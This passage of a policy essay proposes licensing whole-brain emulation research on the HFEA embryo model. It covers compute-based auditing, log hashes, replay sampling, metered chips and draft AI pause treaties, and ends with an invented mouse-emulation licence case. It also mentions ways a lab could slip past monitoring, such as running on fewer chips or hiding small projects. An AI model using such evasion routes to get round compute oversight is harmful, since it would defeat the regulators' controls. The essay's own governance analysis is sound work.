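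Whatever triggers the need for a licence, some project will fall outside the definition. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) described a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and noted doubts about whether it would be feasible or useful. A model that learns to predict a brain's activity need not copy anyone's wiring, so a law about connectomes could fail to cover it. Parliament could let ministers extend the definition by regulations, as it did in 2008.

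### Testing whether a project needs an emulation

The HFEA's necessity test would carry over well, because emulations vary so much in size and ability. A licensing body could require a team to justify each feature that adds ethical risk, such as emulating a whole brain when one region might be enough, or letting connections change when fixed ones might be enough. A scientist studying how insects find food would not be able to justify emulating a mouse.

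The test would sometimes favour the emulation. British scientists must use alternatives to live animals where they can, and a good model of a mouse might be one. To decide whether replacing the mouse reduces suffering, a committee would need a view on whether the emulation can suffer. The committee could avoid the hardest part by assuming that the emulation can, as Anders Sandberg suggests, and then comparing the two experiments on number of subjects, severity and duration.

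The HFEA's tests do not cover danger to people outside the laboratory. Its Licence Committee need not consider where a line of research might lead, which is tolerable because embryo experiments do not endanger such people. An emulation committee would also have to judge whether the results could help someone build general AI. That requires a separate test and different reviewers, and often nobody will know the answer until the experiment is over.

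### Reviewers and the risk of capture

Regulators sometimes come to serve the people they regulate, which economists call capture. The HFEA's main protection against this is its lay majority. Members also declare their interests, and the papers for a January 2025 meeting include one member's consultancy work in the fertility sector (HFEA, 2025). Such links are hard to avoid if a regulator wants members who understand the work.

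Critics still see signs of regulatory capture. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre, a Catholic institute that opposes embryo research, objected in *A briefing on the HFEA consultation* that the HFEA wanted freedom from its duty to visit sites every two years, discretion to extend licences indefinitely, and broader consent from embryo donors. The HFEA's support for a 28-day limit could also be read as a sign of capture. But the HFEA asked for power to fine clinics and for a wider range of penalties, which a captured regulator would be unlikely to want. Its record suggests instead that it trusts the field and wants to concentrate on the worst performers.

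A commentary on genome editing from the Progress Educational Trust criticises two of the HFEA's committees, one of which advises on new science, as poorly resourced and not independent of the licensing authority. An emulation body could keep its scientific advisers separate from the people who grant licences.

The danger would be greater in emulation, because the field is smaller. Most people who understand whole-brain models build them and want them to work, and a few companies could employ many of them. AI safety experts might not be neutral either, since some of them also want emulation to succeed. The body could look for reviewers in neighbouring fields, such as epilepsy, animal welfare and computer security, and pay them enough to study an application properly. It would still depend on applicants to explain what their models do.

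### Counting computation instead of copies

The HFEA can check a laboratory's yearly totals because an embryo can be in only one place. Copying an emulation file leaves the original unchanged, so a laboratory's totals could balance even if someone had kept an unrecorded copy.

A mouse emulation would fit on a portable drive. The Fugaku model of the mouse cortex has about 2,600 connections per neuron. At the same density, a mouse's 70 million neurons would have about 180 billion connections, which would take up about 1.5 terabytes at eight bytes each. Sending the file over a one-gigabit internet link would take a little over three hours.

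A regulator would do better to count computation than stored copies. A stored copy experiences nothing, and running it takes chips, electricity and time, all of which leave traces. For example, a laboratory with 24 chips in a sealed machine has 17,280 chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the log shows one mouse emulation running at normal speed on all the chips for 14 days, that accounts for 8,064 chip-hours, and the electricity meter should show the machine idle for the rest of the month. A large unexplained draw of power would be equivalent to missing embryos.

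Inspectors would need a way to check the log. A computer can reduce a saved file to a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the file. If the law required a hash at the start and end of every run, an inspector could follow an emulation from one run to the next, as the HFEA follows an embryo by its label. The inspector could then pick a minute at random, rerun it from the saved state and see whether the result matched. This works only if the program gives identical results every time, so a licence would have to require such software, even if it ran more slowly.

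An auditor could check a laboratory's log with little computing by replaying a random sample of it. If the laboratory had falsified 5 per cent of the log, 60 randomly chosen minutes would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one falsified minute. But if the emulation can feel, replaying a minute of pain makes the pain happen again. Auditors should therefore replay as little as possible, and the replays should count towards the emulation's allowance of running time.

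Regulators could also build limits into the hardware. Keep the Future Human, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, describes chips that run only a licensed amount of computation before they need new permission, and others that cannot exceed a set speed. He proposes them for AI, but a metered chip could also enforce a limit on simulated days. The chip would have to save the emulation before stopping it, or everything since the last save would be lost when the permit expired.

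Scher and colleagues, whose 2025 draft treaty would restrict advanced AI, think chip controls that can withstand a capable government may need another two to five years of development. Until then, they would rely on resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and heat, and reruns of declared work. For a few emulation laboratories, a sealed room and a power meter might be enough.

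### Conditions, inspections and penalties

Many of the HFEA's licence conditions would transfer with small changes. One named person would be legally responsible for the project. Staff would follow written procedures, and no emulation could be connected to the internet or real machinery. Each licence would cover named premises, but this condition needs rethinking because a team in Edinburgh can run its model on rented computers in Iceland. The regulator could license the data centre separately, as the HFEA licenses two Cambridge buildings for one embryo project, and refuse any centre that its inspectors cannot enter.

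An HFEA inspector may visit a laboratory once in 18 months. If a machine ran an emulation at 100 times normal speed, the emulation would live through 150 years between visits, and through more than seven years in the 28 days that laboratories have to answer a written request. The regulator would have to rely mainly on continuous electronic monitoring, with surprise visits to check that nobody had tampered with the monitors. The HFEA's timetable would be adequate for emulations on the slow machines that now run large models.

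Ending a project would be harder, because nobody can prove that a laboratory has deleted every copy of a file. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring encryption from the start and holding part of the key. Destroying the key would make every encrypted copy unreadable, although any copy taken before encryption would survive. The law would also have to prevent creditors from taking possession of emulations if a company failed.

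Suspending research would be easier with emulations than with embryos. A lab cannot keep an embryo in an incubator until an appeal is decided, but it can store an emulation on a disk for months without harming the emulation or the science. A regulator could therefore suspend a doubtful emulation project early.

British law relies on prison to deter serious breaches of the embryo rules, but a prison sentence threatens an individual scientist more than a large company. The HFEA cannot impose fines, and its discussion paper *Regulatory reform* (2022) notes that the size and ownership of clinics have changed a great deal while the HFEA's powers have stayed much the same. An emulation body might have to regulate large companies from the start, and would need the power to fine them in proportion to their income. It could also confiscate computers and files. Running a human brain without a licence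 would still need to carry a prison sentence, because no fine would be high enough to deter it if the emulation were valuable.

The HFEA spends about £93,000 a year for each member of staff, counting all its costs. At that rate, a licensing body for emulation research with ten staff would need nearly £1 million a year. If five laboratories split the cost equally, each would pay about £186,000, compared with £750 for an embryo research licence. Small university groups could not afford that, and a regulator that depended on two or three companies for its income would find it hard to suspend one of them. The government would therefore have to pay most of the cost.

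### Conditions that helped the HFEA

The HFEA's methods suit a field in which cheating is difficult for reasons that have little to do with the HFEA.

| Condition | Embryo research in Britain | Brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Clinics supply a few hundred embryos a year, and researchers can use each one once | One scan can produce any number of copies |
| Few laboratories | 18 licensed projects in late 2025 | Few teams can map a brain, but anyone can download a published map |
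| Slow work | An embryo takes two weeks to reach the limit | A fast computer could get through two weeks in hours |
| Identifiable donors | Patients consent to one named project | A mouse cannot consent, and a human donor would be dead before the work began |
| Open results | Scientists publish to get credit | A company or an army may profit from keeping results secret |
| Fixed location | The embryo stays in a licensed building | The team, the file and the computer may be in different countries |

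Donors matter to the embryo regime because they can complain. A couple who learned that a laboratory had used their embryo for the wrong project could tell the HFEA. Someone who left their brain for emulation could not complain or withdraw consent after the scan. The emulation might object, but nobody has settled whether it would have the donor's right to withdraw consent. A ban on running emulations of whole human brains would postpone that question.

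Commercial secrecy weakens the check that publication provides. Eon Systems has already kept part of its fly model private, and a company with a profitable mouse emulation would have more reason to do so. Military work could be entirely secret. Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may resist monitoring, and their draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites. A civilian body modelled on the HFEA would have no influence over these sites unless Parliament gave it security-cleared inspectors.

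Work could also move abroad. Embryo research gives some reason for optimism, since professional norms seem to have been enough to keep the New York team of 2016 within 14 days. Emulation has no comparable norms, and the engineers who adapted the fly's map answered to no professional society. Britain could help to write such norms. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that middle powers cannot enforce a pause on AI but can draft and promote standards that rival great powers would not propose. The 14-day rule spread to many countries in much this way.

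Until someone publishes a map of a mouse's brain, the material for a mouse emulation is scarcer than embryos. The few teams able to make the map will need public money or large investors, and a regulator could attach conditions to their work, including how they store and release the map. Once the map is published, the regulator would have to monitor computers all over the world. Although a licensing body would have almost nothing to license before the first map is finished, that is the best time to set one up.

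In *Regulate to Innovate*, Sarah Devaney (2026), the lawyer who chairs the Nuffield Council's working group on the 14-day rule, gives another reason the embryo regime has lasted. She credits an experienced regulator, varied ways of securing compliance and criminal penalties, but thinks the Act would have adapted less successfully without ethical principles such as respect for donors' choices. She also warns that combinations of "live and artificial" are putting pressure on boundaries that were once easy to define. An emulation body would face that difficulty from the start, and Parliament would have to specify what the body was meant to protect.

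### What draft pause agreements would allow

Most proposals for a pause on AI regulate computing power and would cover brain emulation mostly incidentally. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would halt development above a certain amount of computation. In *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, proposes a pause that would start only when AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. Emulation research could continue unlicensed under the first plan if it stayed small, and under the second if nobody thought it dangerous.

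In a worked example in Aguirre's essay, the United States first asks companies to stop the largest training runs and then brings in licences. The example limits the running of AI systems to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations a second. The forum memo estimates that a human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips, which can together perform roughly 10¹⁹ to 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A human emulation could therefore run at 2.5 to 10 times normal speed without exceeding the limit. Aguirre was writing about AI and may not have considered emulation.

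The draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter. It defines AI as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. Scher and colleagues concede in their commentary that this may be too broad, and it would probably include an emulated mouse. The draft's cap of 16 high-end chips outside monitored facilities would also apply to "every supercomputer". The memo's figures, scaled down by the number of neurons, imply that a mouse emulation would need between 8 and 33 chips to run at normal speed, so it could fall on either side of the cap. A laboratory could avoid monitoring by running the emulation more slowly on fewer chips, provided it fitted into their memory.

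An emulation's learning would cause more trouble than its size. The draft defines a "training run" as any process that optimises a system's parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". An emulation whose connections strengthen with experience arguably does this whenever it is awake. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, the point at which a training run needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. At the same rate, a human emulation that learned while running on 10,000 chips would reach the ban threshold after about 28 hours, and one on 40,000 chips after about seven hours.

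The draft leaves ways to license research. Its technical body could exempt activities it considered safe, such as medical technology, unless the United States or China vetoed the exemption. It would also divide restricted research into "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" work. The restrictions would start with AI methods and chips, but the commentary lists connectomics and brain-inspired AI among the fields they might later cover. Each country would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers close to the boundary and to punish violations. A British emulation regulator could do this.

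The licensing body would be less independent than the HFEA. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the boundary of restricted research immediately, but keeping the change beyond 30 days would need approval from the American and Chinese governments. A legal project could therefore become illegal overnight, whereas only Parliament can change the 14-day rule. The technical body would also pass everything it learned to those two governments. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give companies more confidentiality. Its *Article IV* would have the inspecting agency keep the details of declared training runs to itself unless they broke the treaty, so a company with a valuable emulation would prefer that version.

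Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary equipment could pursue a different route to machine intelligence without being noticed. Partly for this reason, they propose asylum and other protection for whistleblowers. A small team could also hide work on emulating an insect or one region of a mouse's brain.

### An invented application: a mouse brain during a pause

In this invented case, a pause like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft is in force, and Britain has an emulation regulator whose committee works much as the HFEA's does. A university group wants to use a published map of one female mouse's brain to study how epileptic seizures spread and how drugs might stop them. It asks to run 20 copies of the emulation for 14 simulated days each, at normal speed, on 24 chips in a commercial data centre. Each emulated mouse would have a virtual body, and its neural connections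 would change as it learned.

| Question | The group's answer | The committee's likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Why a whole brain? | Seizures spread between distant regions | Accept, if reviewers agree that a smaller model would miss this |
| Why a body? | A brain without senses may behave abnormally | Accept, with no connection to real machines |
| Why 20 copies? | Animal trials use groups of this size | Refuse |
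| How will the group limit suffering? | It will stop any run with a prolonged seizure | Accept, and require simulated painkillers where they would not spoil the result |
| Why must the mouse learn? | Each seizure alters connections and makes the next more likely | Adjourn |

The committee would refuse the copies on scientific grounds. Live mice differ from one another, so a drug that works in most of a group of twenty will probably work in other mice. Running twenty copies of one mouse tests the drug on only one animal. Copies do allow a comparison that no animal trial can make, because the group could run the same mouse from the same saved moment with and without a drug. Testing five drugs this way, with one untreated run and two days per run, would take 12 simulated days instead of the 280 requested.

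Reviewers would then want evidence that the emulation's seizures resemble real ones. Because the original mouse was killed for the scan, the group could compare its model only with recordings from other mice. A closer match would make the experiment more useful, but it would also give more reason to think that the emulation suffers as a mouse does. A committee could handle this by applying the rules for live mice throughout.

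It could then write conditions much like the HFEA's. The licence might last one year, cover one sealed machine, and allow up to 12 simulated days plus an hour for inspectors' replays. The group would begin with fixed connections and report the results before asking for more, as Kathy Niakan's team did with its stages of genome editing. The regulator would hold part of the encryption key.

The committee would have difficulty licensing an emulation that learns. On 24 chips, such an emulation would reach the treaty's threshold for inspection after about five days of continuous running. Each of the six two-day runs would stay below the threshold, but together they would come to about two and a half times it, and the draft treaty does not specify whether to add them up. If they count as one training run, the group would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods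 on an approved list, which was written for AI and may not cover synapses. The British committee could not waive either requirement.

Deciding what the group may publish would be just as difficult. To make the emulated mouse learn, the group must work out the rule by which experience changes the connections between a mouse's neurons. If the method works, the emulation might learn from a handful of examples, as living mice do, and AI developers would want to know how. The HFEA has never had to stop anyone publishing. The emulation committee could let the group publish its findings on epilepsy while requiring it to keep the learning rule secret, but then other scientists could not check the findings. The committee also could not judge the danger in advance, because nobody would know whether the rule was useful for AI until the experiment had worked.

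A refusal might achieve little, since the map is public and a laboratory in a country outside the agreement could run it. The committee's most defensible decision would be to license the fixed-connection stage and adjourn the rest, as the HFEA adjourned two embryo projects before approving them in 2026. The group could then study how a single seizure spreads, but not why one seizure makes the next more likely. It would have good reason to apply again the following year, and the committee would have to consider the same two questions.
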